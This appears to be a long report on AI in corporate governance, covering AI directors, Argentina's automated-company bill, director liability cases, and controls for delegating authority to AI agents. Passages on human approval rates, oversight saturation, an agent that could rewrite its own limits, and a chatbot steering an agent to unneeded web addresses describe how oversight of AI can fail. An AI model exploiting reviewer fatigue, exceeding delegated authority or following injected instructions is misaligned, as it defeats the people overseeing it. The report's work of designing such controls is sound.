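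Other proposals would make the software itself a director. Zhaoyi Li, also a law professor, has suggested "artificial fiduciaries", AI systems that would serve as independent directors alongside humans. As with SKAI, their independence would depend on who controls their instructions. A licensing scheme could partly address this problem by having a regulator test each system before a company could appoint it. Compulsory insurance could pay for the harm a system caused.

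In a 2025 preprint of the dissertation on AI in management, Romanova sets out what an autonomous director would need. The first requirement is "algorithmic law", meaning legal rules that a program can apply. The second is a "dedicated operational context", a separate legal setting for AI, so that it doesn't simply inherit rules made for people. Romanova cites Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia as an example of the wrong approach. The system would also train on synthetic data (artificially generated cases), use game theory to plan strategy, and explain its decisions.

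These conditions describe a capable system better than a trustworthy one. The dissertation's prototype covers two narrow tasks, checking data on a board's gender balance and spotting manipulated values of subsidiaries, with the collapsed energy company Enron as the example. Both tasks have fairly clear rules, but the duty of loyalty does not, because a director may have to notice that a deal favours the wrong people even though it breaks no rule. Romanova also writes that existing AI systems operate practically in a legal vacuum, but the rules requiring directors to be natural persons already settle the main question for directors.

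### Argentina's automated companies

The most ambitious reform is a bill to overhaul Argentina's 1972 company law, which President Javier Milei's government sent to Congress on 29 May 2026. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, companies could do business entirely through AI agents, without employees, if they put the word "Automated" in their names. The bill would also create a blockchain-based form of company, similar to the DAO that Dictador announced for its rum collectors.

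BusinessDay reports that the bill recognises the company, which AI may then run, but the AI itself would not become a legal person. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), even the blockchain form needs a human representative to sign whatever requires a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. A director who configures or supervises the AI would remain answerable for what it does.

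Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the plan before a Senate committee in June. Critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Specialists gave the committee differing opinions later that month (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

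### Can money replace punishment?

The main argument against AI directors is that the usual penalties do not work on them. A human director who commits fraud may go to prison, lose friends and never get another board seat. German law bars people convicted of certain insolvency and fraud offences from management boards for five years. A similar ban on a program would have little effect if its developer could release a new version under another name.

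An owner could also write an AI director's instructions, collect the profits and then blame the software for a decision that ruined a supplier. According to The Next Web, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that removing an accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. Mauricio París, a lawyer quoted in ECIJA's *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026), called full legal personality for such entities "a surrender of the law to technology".

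Milei replied to Harari that someone cheated by an AI would be better off with a company's assets to claim against than with no protection at all, and that autonomous firms would face the same penalties as companies whose human managers break the law. *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente Javier Milei, 2026) argues that if AI companies are riskier, tying identifiable assets to their activities becomes more important. Milei also argues that Harari contradicts himself by warning both that an AI would be reckless because it can't go to prison and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei concludes that AI firms would probably be more cautious than humans.

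That conclusion doesn't fit the evidence from simulations. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two runs out of three. A model tries to avoid bankruptcy only as far as its training and instructions lead it to, and it succeeds only if it is competent enough.

The argument about assets is better, but it depends on how much the company has to lose. Suppose an AI director can earn its company $2 million from a deal that has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the deal should not go ahead. The company, however, can't lose more than it has. If it pays out the $2 million before any claim arrives, its own calculation looks like this:

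| Assets a court can seize | Company's expected loss | Does the deal pay for the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | Yes |
| $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
| $20 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| $50 million | $5 million | No |

A legal minimum for capital, or compulsory insurance, could therefore deter a bad deal without any threat of prison, provided the minimum is high enough. An insurer that understood the risk would charge at least $5 million to cover this deal in full, which would make the deal unprofitable. In Delaware, section 142(c) already lets a company secure its officers' fidelity with a bond.

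Insurers would find it hard to price cover for AI directors, though. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a year, an insurer can plan for about ten claims. If all 1,000 use the same model and share one fault, the average is still ten, but most years bring no claims and one year in a hundred brings 1,000. Sharing a model also has an advantage for regulators, who could suspend a licensed model at every company at once, which they can't do with a type of human director.

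Money works best as a remedy when courts can measure the harm and a payment can repair it. It works less well for bribery or a worker's death, where the law punishes people as well as compensating victims. Argentina's bill includes a human promoter, which suggests that its drafters were not ready to rely on the company's assets alone.

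## Who is liable when software shapes an executive decision

Anyone who loses money because of an AI system's advice has to sue a company or a person, because the software can't pay. Courts that have heard such cases so far have treated AI as a tool of whoever used it. Even so, the company or person sued may not have to pay, because the law protects directors when an honest decision turns out badly.

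An invented case shows how the rules fit together. Harbour Foods, a Delaware company, licenses an AI system that values businesses. Its finance chief gives the system the accounts of a meal-delivery firm. The system values the firm at $260 million and recommends buying it, and Harbour's board approves a price of $200 million at a single meeting. Within a year Harbour discovers that most of the firm's subscribers never existed and that the firm is worthless, and Harbour's shareholders sue.

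### The company

Harbour itself lost the $200 million, so its shareholders would normally bring a derivative suit, in which they enforce the company's claim against its directors, officers or advisers. Any money they won would go to Harbour. The company becomes a defendant when its software harms someone else.

The best-known ruling of that kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for one within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after the trip, and Air Canada refused a refund. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held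 that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one concerned a statement rather than an action such as placing an order. But its reasoning would easily apply to Harbour. If the system had emailed the meal-delivery firm's suppliers a false promise of payment and they had reasonably relied on it, Harbour would have trouble blaming the system.

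California adopted part of this reasoning in Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers and users might otherwise escape liability if nobody can trace a system's decision to human oversight.

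The statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the injured person must still prove the rest of the case. Defendants can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party shares the blame. The foreseeability argument may partly restore the banned defence. The two are different claims in law, but a company with an opaque system could use much the same evidence for both.

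### A takeover plan from ChatGPT

In March 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled on a plan that a chief executive had drawn up with a chatbot's help. Krafton, a South Korean games company, had bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500 million, plus up to $250 million if the studio's games sold well. According to the ruling, *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), Krafton forecast in 2025 that the extra payment would be about $192 million, and its chief executive, Changhan Kim, looked for a way to avoid paying it.

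A colleague warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. ChatGPT's first answer was also that the payment would be difficult to cancel. It later produced a strategy that included locking the studio out of its own publishing platform. Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month, then fired the studio's three leaders.

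The court held that Krafton had broken the purchase contract. It gave the studio's chief executive his job back, extended the period for earning the extra payment and left damages for a second phase. The judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT's acts counted as Krafton's, because Krafton's own people carried out the plan. The case was also about a contract, so the court did not rule on whether Kim had breached any duty as a director.

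Kim admitted deleting some of the chats, but enough evidence survived to show where the plan came from. The law firm Sidley warns in *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* that legal privilege may not cover an executive's prompts if no lawyer was giving advice. If Harbour's finance chief had asked the system to "make the strongest case for this deal", the shareholders' lawyers would probably find the request.

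Investors could also sue Harbour directly if it had falsely announced that AI had verified the subscribers. In the lecture *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, New South Wales Chief Justice Bell (2026) cites a count of 51 AI-related securities class actions in the United States in five years.

### What the directors owed

The shareholders' main targets would be the directors who approved the purchase. *AI In The C-Suite* (Mojica, 2026) describes their two duties under Delaware law. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of all important information reasonably available before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves.

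The business judgment rule makes a breach of care hard to prove. Courts presume that directors without a conflict of interest made an informed decision in good faith, and shareholders must show gross negligence to overcome that presumption. The Delaware Supreme Court found gross negligence in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), where directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without studying its value. Harbour's single meeting looks similar, but its directors had a valuation. The collapse of the meal-delivery firm would not by itself prove gross negligence, since the court would look at what Harbour's directors did before they voted.

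Section 174 of Britain's Companies Act requires a director to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same job, and requires more of a director with special expertise. If Harbour were British, a director who used to build valuation models would have less excuse for missing a flaw in the system's method. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. They can take advice from software, but they still have to make up their own minds. Bell finds it difficult to reconcile VITAL's apparent veto at Deep Knowledge Ventures with how a healthy board decides collectively.

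In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the Australian corporate regulator ASIC sued directors of the property group Centro, who had approved accounts that classed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Justice Middleton accepted that directors could delegate the preparation of accounts, but held that they had to understand the contents and make further enquiries where the figures called for it.

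*ASIC v Bekier*, decided in early 2026, applied that principle to AI. The case concerned money-laundering risks at the casino company Star, and nobody had accused its directors of misusing AI. The directors argued that they could not reasonably read hundreds of pages before each meeting, some of which arrived only minutes beforehand (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*). Justice Lee replied that boards can control the information they receive, and suggested that AI might help them with the overload if they used it openly. But he said the duty "remains personal, and it requires informed human judgment" (quoted in Johnson Winter Slattery, 2026).

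Harbour's directors could therefore use an AI summary as a guide to the papers, but not as a substitute for thinking about the deal. Australia's business judgment rule requires directors to rationally believe that their decision is in the company's interests. Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation could meet that test, because the reasoning has to be the director's own.

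Directors can still take advice from opaque systems. They can't observe an investment banker's thinking either, but they can test the banker's reasons. At Harbour, the useful question was how anyone had checked that the subscribers existed. If the finance chief had answered that the system took the figures from the seller's accounts, a director could have seen the weakness without understanding machine learning.

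Directors might one day face the opposite complaint, that they failed to use AI. Patrick O'Malley, a law professor whom Bell quotes, expects courts to ask whether a board used every generative AI tool that could have added value. Bell thinks requiring boards to consult everything available online may be too prescriptive, and would instead ask whether the board had enough reliable information. Bell's test is better for boards that must decide within days, because another tool could always have turned up more information.

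### Does section 141(e) cover software?

Delaware directors have a further defence in section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, which fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees or board committees. It also covers reports from "any other person" if the director reasonably believes the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

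On the narrow reading, the section does not cover software, because an AI system isn't an officer, an employee, a committee or a person. Mojica adds that an AI system can't bear responsibility or explain the limits of its methods as an expert would, and that all the cases on the section so far involve information from humans. The National Law Review (2023) points out that California's equivalent statute also lists only certain kinds of person. Australia's is stricter because it also requires directors to independently assess the advice.

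Under the wider reading, directors who rely on software are relying on the people behind it. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) includes vendors among those directors may rely on, provided the reliance is informed. A vendor is usually a company, and therefore a legal person. The section's purpose also supports this reading. According to Uebler's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (2020), the section encourages directors to take expert advice, and it would be odd to discourage them from using a tool that was more accurate than the available humans. Harbour's lawyers might even argue that a valuation stored in the company's files is one of its "records".

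The narrow reading fits the words better. The vendor is an expert in building models, and it never examined the meal-delivery firm. Also, a forecast of what a business is worth is an opinion, while "records" suggests facts such as past sales.

The choice may seldom decide a case, though, because a human usually presents the software's work. Harbour's directors received the valuation from their finance chief, so they relied on an officer. Mojica leaves open whether section 141(e) protects directors whose experts rely on AI. Bell suggests that, under the Australian statute, a director may also need to believe that the adviser is competent at using AI. If Harbour's board knew that the finance chief had first opened the program that week, its reliance would be hard to defend. Even without section 141(e), the directors would lose only if the shareholders proved gross negligence or worse.

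### Failures of oversight

Shareholders can bring a different claim, named after the 1996 *Caremark* decision, when a board fails to oversee the company. They must show that the directors either made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Either failure breaches the directors' duty of loyalty. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) report in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI as of May 2026.

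A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that *Caremark* requires directors to make a good-faith effort to validate and supervise a model, but not to understand how it works internally. Mojica worries that this standard is too lenient, because a board could install a system that catches only 40% of illegal payments and still escape liability.

The example is less alarming if the payments recur. If the system has an independent 40% chance of catching each one, it has a 92% chance of flagging at least one of five (1 − 0.6⁵). Directors who ignored that flag would face a serious risk of liability. But repetition doesn't help if the system always misses this kind of payment.

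A single bad acquisition is mainly a business risk, so *Caremark* is a poor fit for Harbour. That would change if the directors had done nothing after seeing tests in which the system repeatedly accepted false accounts.

### When the directors would pay

Even directors who breached their duty of care might owe nothing. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) identifies section 102(b)(7) as the main source of a Delaware company's limited power to modify directors' duties. The section lets a charter waive damages for a breach of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large Delaware companies have such a waiver. If Harbour does too, the result would depend on what its directors did:

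| What the directors did | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Questioned the finance chief and had an outside firm check the subscribers | The business judgment rule protects them |
| Relied on the finance chief's report, which used the system's valuation | Probably protected, unless they had reason to doubt it |
| Asked the system themselves and approved the deal without reading its analysis | Possibly grossly negligent, but the waiver blocks damages |
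| Knew that the system had accepted false accounts before and ignored it | Possibly in bad faith, so the waiver doesn't help |

### The officer who ran the system

The finance chief has less protection than the board. Section 141(e) applies only to directors. A charter can waive some of an officer's liability too, but not in a derivative suit like this one. The finance chief also chose the data, wrote the prompt and presented the result, so the shareholders have more conduct to question than they do with a director who attended one meeting.

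In *Bekier*, ASIC reports, the court found Star's former chief executive and its former chief legal and risk officer in breach of their duties but dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors. The judge later disqualified both executives and ordered them to pay penalties. Bell explains that directors may rely on managers without checking their work unless the directors know, or should know, of facts that make the reliance unreasonable. Executives are supposed to tell directors about those facts.

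At Harbour, who is liable might depend on whether the finance chief's report disclosed that the system had not verified the subscribers. If it did, the directors would have to explain why they went ahead. If it didn't, the finance chief would have to explain the omission.

### The vendor

Harbour would first sue the sellers, who had invented the subscribers, but they might have spent the money. The software vendor may be richer, but its contract probably limits its liability. Software contracts commonly cap damages at about a year's fees. If Harbour paid $300,000 a year for the system, a one-year cap would limit its recovery from the vendor to 0.15% of its loss.

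A negligence claim might avoid the cap, depending on how the cap is worded. If California law applied, the vendor couldn't argue that its system had acted autonomously. It could still argue that Harbour was partly at fault for using unaudited accounts. That argument would be good if the vendor had told customers to verify the accounts first, but weak if it had advertised the system as able to detect fraud.

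Bell asks whether a vendor could also be liable for its involvement in a director's breach of duty. He suggests it may matter whether the vendor supplied a finished product or the customer configured the system and chose its data. Suing a vendor based abroad would also raise the question of which country's courts can hear the case. A vendor could seldom be a "shadow director", a person whose instructions a board habitually follows, because it normally supplies a tool and gives no instructions about particular deals. In Australia, the software can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person.

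### Why decisions to adopt AI are hard to challenge

The shareholders might also challenge Harbour's earlier decision to license the system. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that such challenges nearly always fail. It describes boards' decisions to adopt AI as "pretty watertight" against claims that directors breached their duty to act in the company's best interests. Irish courts ask mainly whether the directors honestly believed they were helping the company. Australia applies a more objective test, but shareholders there still struggle to get a case into court and then to prove a breach. The article considers this protection arguably useful, because a company can suffer from adopting AI too early or too late.

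It also identifies exceptions. A court could step in if a director never considered the company's interests or withheld important information. For instance, the head of a board's technology committee might know that an audit had found faults in a system but not tell the board before it extends the system to the whole company. Using AI for unlawful purposes or lying to investors about it would also be hard to defend as an honest attempt to help the company. Shareholders who accuse a board of plain incompetence would do better to rely on the duty of care, which has a more objective standard.

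The argument is convincing about the decision to adopt AI, but that decision doesn't protect everything a board later does with the system. Harbour's directors could have had excellent reasons to license the software and still been careless about the $200 million purchase.

Montagnani and Passador (2026) challenge the deference that judges give directors. It assumes that directors used informed judgment, which is doubtful if they neither understood nor questioned an opaque system. The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but Montagnani and Passador argue that its requirements for oversight and traceability change what people expect of boards. If courts agree, boards that can't show what they checked will face the greatest risk of liability.

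### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. Neither the maker nor the user of a machine that learns from experience can predict everything it will do. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

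Harbour's system could fit this description. Suppose it had learned from thousands of past deals that fast-growing subscriptions indicate a valuable firm, and nobody could have known that this would make it overlook obvious signs of fraud. On Matthias's view, nobody would be responsible for that error.

Corporate lawyers can reply that the law assigns responsibility without tracing every cause. The purchase contract binds Harbour because its board approved the contract. The directors answer for how they prepared their decision, which they could control even if they could not control the model. Long before AI, companies made mistakes that no one person caused, for example when dozens of employees each contributed a little to a bad forecast.

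The reply works well for outsiders such as Moffatt, who needed only one defendant able to pay. It helps Harbour's shareholders less, because the law may identify the directors as responsible for the decision and then excuse them from paying. The same would be true if a human analyst had made the error. The business judgment rule leaves the cost of honest mistakes with shareholders so that directors remain willing to take risks, a trade-off that AI makes more visible.

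The reply fails if no company or person is behind the software. Besides the ownerless newsletter, Fagan discusses an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which AI agents create other agents without instructions from anyone. Cowen thinks nobody would own the new agents. Fagan would assign an agent on a firm's own server to that firm, but one running in the cloud might have no owner at first, and a person it harmed during that time might have nobody to sue.

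### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a nearly opposite problem, which she calls the "moral crumple zone". A person with little control over an automated system takes too much of the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Britain's Post Office scandal, which Bell cites as a warning, fits the idea well. The Post Office wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches after its Horizon software showed money missing from their accounts.

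Whether Harbour's finance chief is in the same position depends on the facts. A finance chief who picked the system, ignored the vendor's warnings and hid the system's limits from the board had plenty of control and deserves much of the blame. But if the board insisted on using the system and allowed two days for the work, and the vendor refused to explain how the system produced its valuations, the finance chief had little power to prevent the mistake, even though their name was on the report.

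A court should take those limits into account, since an officer who did everything possible in two days is unlikely to have been grossly negligent. Harbour could still fire the finance chief, and defending a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. The law also adds to the pressure on the officer, because section 141(e) lets the directors defend themselves by citing the officer's report but doesn't let the officer cite the software. Elish's concern therefore fits this case better than Matthias's. A finance chief in that position would be wise to tell the board in writing what there had been no time to check, because the directors would then find it much harder to claim they had relied on the report in good faith.

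## Safeguards proposed for delegating authority to software

Most safeguards that regulators and researchers propose for AI agents resemble the ones companies already use for employees, such as spending limits, sign-offs and records. They work best on small, frequent decisions like purchases, where a computer can enforce a limit, and less well on strategic advice, because software can influence a decision without doing anything a limit would block. Most of these safeguards are voluntary. The EU's main rules on human oversight of AI don't apply until December 2027, and even then they won't cover most board decisions.

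### A written delegation

Harbour's finance chief could warn the board only after the valuation system had run. A company can also set written limits before a system runs. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for companies using AI agents, recommends giving an agent authority that is narrow, recorded, limited in time and not transferable. Employees should not be able to give an agent more power than they have themselves. These limits guard against agents that treat anything not forbidden as permitted.

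One of IMDA's case studies is the payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payout. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The maximum payout limits the total loss, but it would not stop the agent from accepting a false expense claim that falls within the limits.

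Suppose Harbour lets an agent buy packaging for one factory. The delegation might read:

- *Scope.* The agent may buy boxes, labels and tape from the six suppliers on the attached list.
- *Limits.* It may spend up to $2,000 on an order and $12,000 in a calendar month. Orders for the same kind of goods within seven days count as one order, whichever supplier receives them.
- *Approval.* Dana Ruiz, the purchasing manager, decides on orders above these limits, up to $10,000 each. The finance chief decides on larger ones. If nobody answers within one working day, the answer is no.
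- *Not allowed.* The agent may not add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details, pay in advance or pass its authority to another agent.
- *End.* The delegation expires on 30 June 2027. If the model changes before then, the agent must stop until it has passed its tests again. Ruiz or anyone in the finance team can suspend it at once.

Harbour's payment system enforces the limits, so they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions. IMDA prefers such controls to instructions in a prompt.

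| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Orders $1,400 of boxes, its first box order in two weeks | The order goes through and the system logs it |
| Orders $3,500 of labels | The system holds the order and sends Ruiz the price, the supplier and the reason. She can approve, change or reject it |
| Needs $4,800 of boxes and places three orders of $1,600 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | Monday's order goes through. Tuesday's would bring the week's total for boxes to $3,200, so the system holds it, and Wednesday's too |

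The seven-day rule applies whatever the agent's motives, even if the agent no longer has Monday's order in memory. The monthly limit is also necessary because, without it, the agent could spend $2,000 on each of the three kinds of goods on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29, or $30,000 in a month, without asking anyone.

Limits cap the size of a mistake but don't improve the agent's decisions. Harbour's agent could still buy up to $10,000 of unneeded tape in a month through five weekly orders, much as the café agent Mona bought too many rubber gloves. Lower limits would reduce that loss, but Ruiz would receive more requests and may stop reading them carefully.

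### Decisions reserved for humans

A company can also bar the agent from some decisions. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the mistake could be undone and whether a human could realistically review each step. An agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

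A board could reserve for itself decisions about takeovers, the appointment of executives and any change to the delegation. If an agent could change its own delegation, it could raise any limit the board had set.

The weakness of requiring human approval is that it reserves only the formal decision for the company. At Bank of Singapore, according to IMDA, AI agents draft memos on where clients' wealth came from, and human reviewers give final approval. If reviewers seldom change a draft, the agents have real authority over the result, as the well-informed adviser does in Aghion and Tirole's model.

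### A named person in charge

Britain's Senior Managers regime, which covers banks and many other financial firms, requires a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, regulators can act against a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime was not designed for AI agents, but a firm could use the same method to make one executive responsible for each agent. This addresses the risk that the vendor, the IT department and the users all assume someone else is checking the agent.

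Naming a responsible executive achieves little by itself. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisation chart is not an oversight control. A company should be able to show who reviews the system, what that person can decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. The named executive also needs the authority to refuse a system, and enough time and staff to examine it, to avoid Elish's "moral crumple zone", in which people are blamed for failures they had little control over.

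### When approval becomes a habit

IMDA advises companies to require human approval before an agent does anything irreversible or high-stakes, such as making a payment or deleting data. The approver can then stop a bad order before any money leaves the company, but only if they examine it.

The best figures on human approval come from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most commands are harmless, so that rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, human testers caught 143, or 13.6%, while an automated classifier caught 89%, according to the software vendor Hyrax, relaying Anthropic's results. The humans blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

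Anthropic used these results to justify making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the comparison's outcome. The testers also had less at stake than a manager spending the company's money. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, though the later commands may have been harder to judge. If humans and the classifier missed commands independently, using both would catch about 90.5%, hardly more than the classifier would alone.

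*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files and linked 105 of them to weak user review. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports had both problems.

People still pay attention to some decisions, however. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, though they approve nearly all individual commands. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Harbour might therefore get better oversight by having Ruiz review a monthly purchasing plan than by sending her every order.

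The volume of decisions also limits human review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than people can review, and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails. A reviewer who needs three minutes to check an order can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If she approves more than that, some orders have not been properly checked.

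IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long each review takes. Both figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. A reviewer who rejects 3% of orders may have picked out exactly the bad ones or may be clicking at random.

Planted errors are a better test of a reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes them among its remedies, along with rotating reviewers and keeping reviewers separate from people who benefit from approval. Harbour could slip 20 faulty orders into the queue each quarter and block payment on them. If Ruiz catches only four, her approval is a weak safeguard, however long she spends on it. But she may learn to spot the planted orders without getting better at finding real errors.

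Mitchell and colleagues also argue that supervising AI weakens the skills a supervisor needs. A purchasing manager who no longer negotiates prices will gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad price. Rotating reviewers helps only if they spend the rest of their time doing the work themselves.

### Writing down a view first

People are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. Directors can reduce it by recording their view of a proposal, with a reason, before they open the software's recommendation. The records would also help measure the software's real authority. If a board records its views on 40 proposals in a year and the majority view changes on 12 of them after directors read the recommendation, the software may have changed up to 30% of the decisions. The share could be lower because directors also persuade one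 another.

This safeguard takes little time and is one of the few that work on an AI's advice as well as its actions. It fails if directors form their first view from an AI summary of the papers, or if they write "approve" every time to save effort. Boards could reserve it for their few largest decisions, where the extra half-hour is easiest to justify.

### Logs, tests and new versions

A log should let someone reconstruct a decision. For advice to a board, it should record the documents the software received, the prompt, the model version, the answer and what the humans then did. IMDA recommends logs that nobody can delete. The person using the software should not control its records. Krafton's chief executive, for example, deleted some of his chats with ChatGPT.

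The EU will require companies that use high-risk AI to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That is short for a strategic decision, since Harbour took up to a year to discover that the subscribers did not exist. IMDA also warns that the reasoning a model writes out may not accurately explain why it acted, which limits the value of logs as evidence. Executives who dislike being recorded may use a private chatbot instead, so a company also needs a rule against that.

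Testing is meant to find faults before they cost money. IMDA recommends running the whole task many times under realistic conditions, including errors and unusual cases, and checking whether the agent asks for approval when it should. In one trial by Google and Singaporean government agencies, a malicious chatbot sometimes got an agent to open web addresses it had no reason to visit. A dishonest supplier could try the same with Harbour's agent.

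An agent can pass every test and still make serious errors in use. One that gets 3% of orders badly wrong has about a 5% chance of passing 100 tests without an error, and at 40 orders a month it would make more than one bad order a month on average. IMDA advises a full review after a material change, such as a new model, and a lighter one after a small change to the prompt. But even a small change in wording can alter a recommendation, so a company should rerun at least a short standard test after every change.

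### The tech nirvana fallacy

All these controls depend on the people who set them up. *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2020) criticised the prediction that technology would solve the problems of corporate governance and make boards redundant. The fallacy is the tendency to compare supposedly perfect machines with error-prone humans. Someone still chooses the software, configures it and decides what data it sees. If that person has a conflict of interest, the software's output will reflect it.

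Brian Stafford of Diligent told Birchall about a chief executive who, after hearing about Diligent's board bot, said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI and asked whether it could cost half as much as they did. "I want to make them nervous," the chief executive said. He was half joking, but directors are supposed to supervise the chief executive, and if he picks the software that replaces them, he is choosing his own supervisor.

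Enriques and Zetzsche doubt that competition between vendors would solve this, even though a vendor could build a reputation for protecting shareholders. They argue that a few suppliers tend to dominate software markets. The more a vendor adapts a product to one company, the more that company's managers shape it, and the less shareholders can learn from the vendor's reputation. Most importantly, vendors have to please whoever buys the software, and if those buyers already shared shareholders' interests, there would be little conflict to resolve.

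Unbiased software can still be given biased data. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge, which made the bank's results look better. Enriques and Zetzsche point out that software could have caught the fraud only with access to data from the bank's everyday operations. A program given only the reports for the board would have detected healthy growth. Keeping the data in-house, as SKAI's closed system does, protects secrets but does not make the software independent of management.

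Enriques and Zetzsche propose that a committee of independent directors oversee contracts with developers, the design of important algorithms and possibly the pay of the company's own programmers. Managers would still choose the technology, because leaving that choice to the committee would slow the business down. They admit that independent directors know less than managers and that reviewing an algorithm afterwards has limited value.

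Since 2020, language models have made it possible for a manager to tilt a recommendation by adding a sentence to the prompt, without help from a sympathetic programmer. But an independent director can check for this by giving the same papers to the same model with a neutral prompt, or to a rival model, and comparing the answers. The committee should therefore control at least one copy of the system and have its own access to the underlying data.

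Independence from the vendor is harder to secure. IMDA recommends asking vendors to disclose how a system handles data and to provide logs of its actions. If a vendor refuses, the company can choose another vendor or give the system less to do. By default, the drug company MSD confines agents built into a supplier's software to that supplier's product. This limits the damage a faulty agent can do, but it does not prevent biased recommendations.

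### Telling shareholders

Enriques and Zetzsche would also require listed companies to disclose to shareholders how they govern such technology, including whether a board committee oversees it, whether any director is an expert, how the company pays its developers and how the board reviews upgrades. The aim is to expose boards that do none of this. They oppose publishing the code itself, because rivals could copy it and outsiders could learn little from it without the company's data.

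Such disclosures easily turn into standard phrases like "The audit committee oversees AI," which could describe a thorough review or one slide a year. Figures would be harder to fake, such as how many of the software's recommendations the board rejected or how often the software's vote decided the outcome. Companies that give software a grand title could also be asked to state its powers in the same announcement.

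### Stopping the software and insuring against it

A company needs to be able to switch the software off, and it needs to decide in advance who can do so. IMDA recommends defining which alarms halt an agent, and blocking its actions by default if nobody is available to approve them. If the chief executive chose the system, someone who doesn't report to the chief executive, such as the chair of the audit committee, should also have the power to suspend it.

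Stopping an agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed. It may also be impractical if the staff who used to do the work have left or forgotten how. IMDA warns about this loss of skills and recommends training to preserve them. Harbour could check that its staff can still do the work by having them buy packaging without the agent for one day each quarter.

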